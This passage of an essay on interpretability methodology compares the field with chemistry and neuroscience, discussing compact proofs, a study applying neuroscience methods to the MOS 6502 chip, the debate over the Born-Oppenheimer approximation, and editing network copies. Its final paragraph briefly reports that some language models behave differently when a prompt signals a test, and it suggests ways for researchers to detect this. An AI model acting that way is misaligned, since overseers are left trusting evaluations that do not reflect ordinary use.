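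The compact proofs method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together by turning it into a proof that the network reaches a minimum level of performance. A brute-force proof that a network adds correctly modulo 113 would run the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to prove nearly as much with less computation, and the amount of computation saved measures how much they understand. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

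Explanatory virtues help researchers choose among explanations already proposed, much as DP4 helps chemists choose among candidate structures. These virtues don't settle whether to look for neurons, directions or algorithms. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis too. In their example, neuroscientists studying the prefrontal cortex left out the neurons that individually responded to a task and could still read information about the task from the activity of many remaining neurons, so single neurons were not the only place to look.

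This is sensible advice, and it lets interpretability researchers start work without agreeing on a definition. But unlike chemists, they then have to test what kind of structure to look for as well as which structure is right.

### Understanding a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much standard neuroscience methods reveal about a system that is fully accessible and already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Other people had already photographed the chip, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it with these methods.

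They knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the contents of its registers (small internal stores) or sends them through a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. The analyses found plenty of patterns but very little of this:

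| Analysis | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, and 1,560 stopped all three games | Transistors serve general parts such as adders, not particular games |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
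| Measuring rhythms in the average activity of each region | Different regions had different rhythms | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) seemed not to affect the registers | It does affect them |
| Reducing all activity to six combined signals | Some matched the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

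Disabling any one of the remaining 385 transistors stopped one or two of the three games. Someone who did not know the design might have concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

The rhythms are the closest thing in the study to a spectrum. Because the simulation was deterministic, they depended lawfully on the chip, and their frequencies differed between regions, much as peaks differ between functional groups. They were still useless for working out the design, because no theory connects a chip's rhythms to its adders in the way that chemical theory connects a peak's position to the nearby atoms.

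One reply is that Jonas and Kording used the wrong methods. Engineers have methods designed for reverse engineering chips, and *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) cites several from before 2017 that recover functional modules or multi-bit words from a chip's wiring. The experiments were also narrow, because the chip only started games. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. An interchange intervention on the number in a register might have been even more informative.

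They also concede that the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test. A researcher with a good understanding of binary numbers could look for an adder. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this approach for networks, starting with an algorithm that could produce the behaviour and then looking for signs of it inside. It also warns that most models trained on complex tasks have no obvious candidate algorithm, and suggests using what researchers learn in simple cases to guide the search in harder ones.

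These replies are right, and they make the study's lesson more specific. Better methods would probably have succeeded because they are designed to find adders, registers and words, which engineers know a processor contains. The standard analyses failed because they were designed without that knowledge. Interpretability researchers have little comparable knowledge of language models.

A different objection is that a processor is too unlike a brain for the comparison to be useful. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, and they have far more redundancy than a chip. Neural networks, like the chip, don't vary in this way, but their redundancy is more like a brain's, as the backup connections in GPT-2 small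 showed. This redundancy would make some of the methods less informative on a network than on the chip.

### Whether molecules have a structure

Philosophers dispute whether chemists' agreement about the form of the answer rests on solid physics. In quantum mechanics, the full equation for a molecule includes only its nuclei, its electrons and the forces between them. Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate both have 48 electrons and the same set of 14 nuclei, so they have the same equation. To calculate the properties of either one, chemists usually start by choosing positions for the nuclei, so they put in much of the structure themselves.

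Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, argue that this step contradicts quantum mechanics, because a nucleus fixed in place has both an exact position and an exact momentum, which the uncertainty principle rules out. Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2024), in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, reply that the approximation requires only that heavy nuclei stay within a small region and have much less kinetic energy than the electrons, not that they be fixed. The fixed positions are a mathematical device, and the conclusions still hold when the nuclei can move a little.

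This seems a good answer to the charge of contradiction. But Lombardi and colleagues consider a different problem more serious. The solutions of the full equation have symmetries that real molecules lack, so it is unclear how the equation alone could account for two isomers. Defending the approximation does not solve this problem, because it arises before anyone makes an approximation.

Neither side doubts that the approximation works in practice. Chemists were drawing bonds decades before quantum mechanics existed, and they trust structures mainly because structures predict what compounds will do. So interpretability researchers can make progress without deriving a definition of mechanism from first principles. They could adopt one because it works, but it would have to work on many networks, as the idea of a bonded structure has for millions of compounds.

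### Copying, editing and repeating

Unlike chemists, AI researchers can also copy a network and edit any part of it. Different laboratories can study the same network without worrying about impurities or decay. Researchers can repeat a run exactly if they fix any random choices and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that observations of a network are exact, while other sciences are limited by the precision of their instruments.

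The effect of an exact edit can still be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanently destroying the region disrupted the song only for a while. Suddenly silencing the region had disturbed other regions that depended on it. Similarly, when an attention head is removed from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. The change in output after an edit therefore reflects both the missing part and the response of the rest of the network.

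Combining several edits can help separate the two. In mice preparing to move, researchers silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, and its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side could apparently keep the plan and restore it to the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone. Combining edits like this takes great skill in an animal and is impossible in a molecule, but a researcher can try thousands of combinations on identical copies of a network.

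Repeating a test exactly is less helpful when the test itself affects the result. Some language models behave differently when a prompt contains signs that it is a test, whereas ethyl acetate gives the same spectrum whatever the chemist is trying to find out. Repeating the test would only reproduce the model's test behaviour, and an accurate account of the activations might describe a mechanism that matters less in ordinary use. Researchers can reduce this risk by also recording activations during ordinary use, and by removing the signs of a test from the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes.
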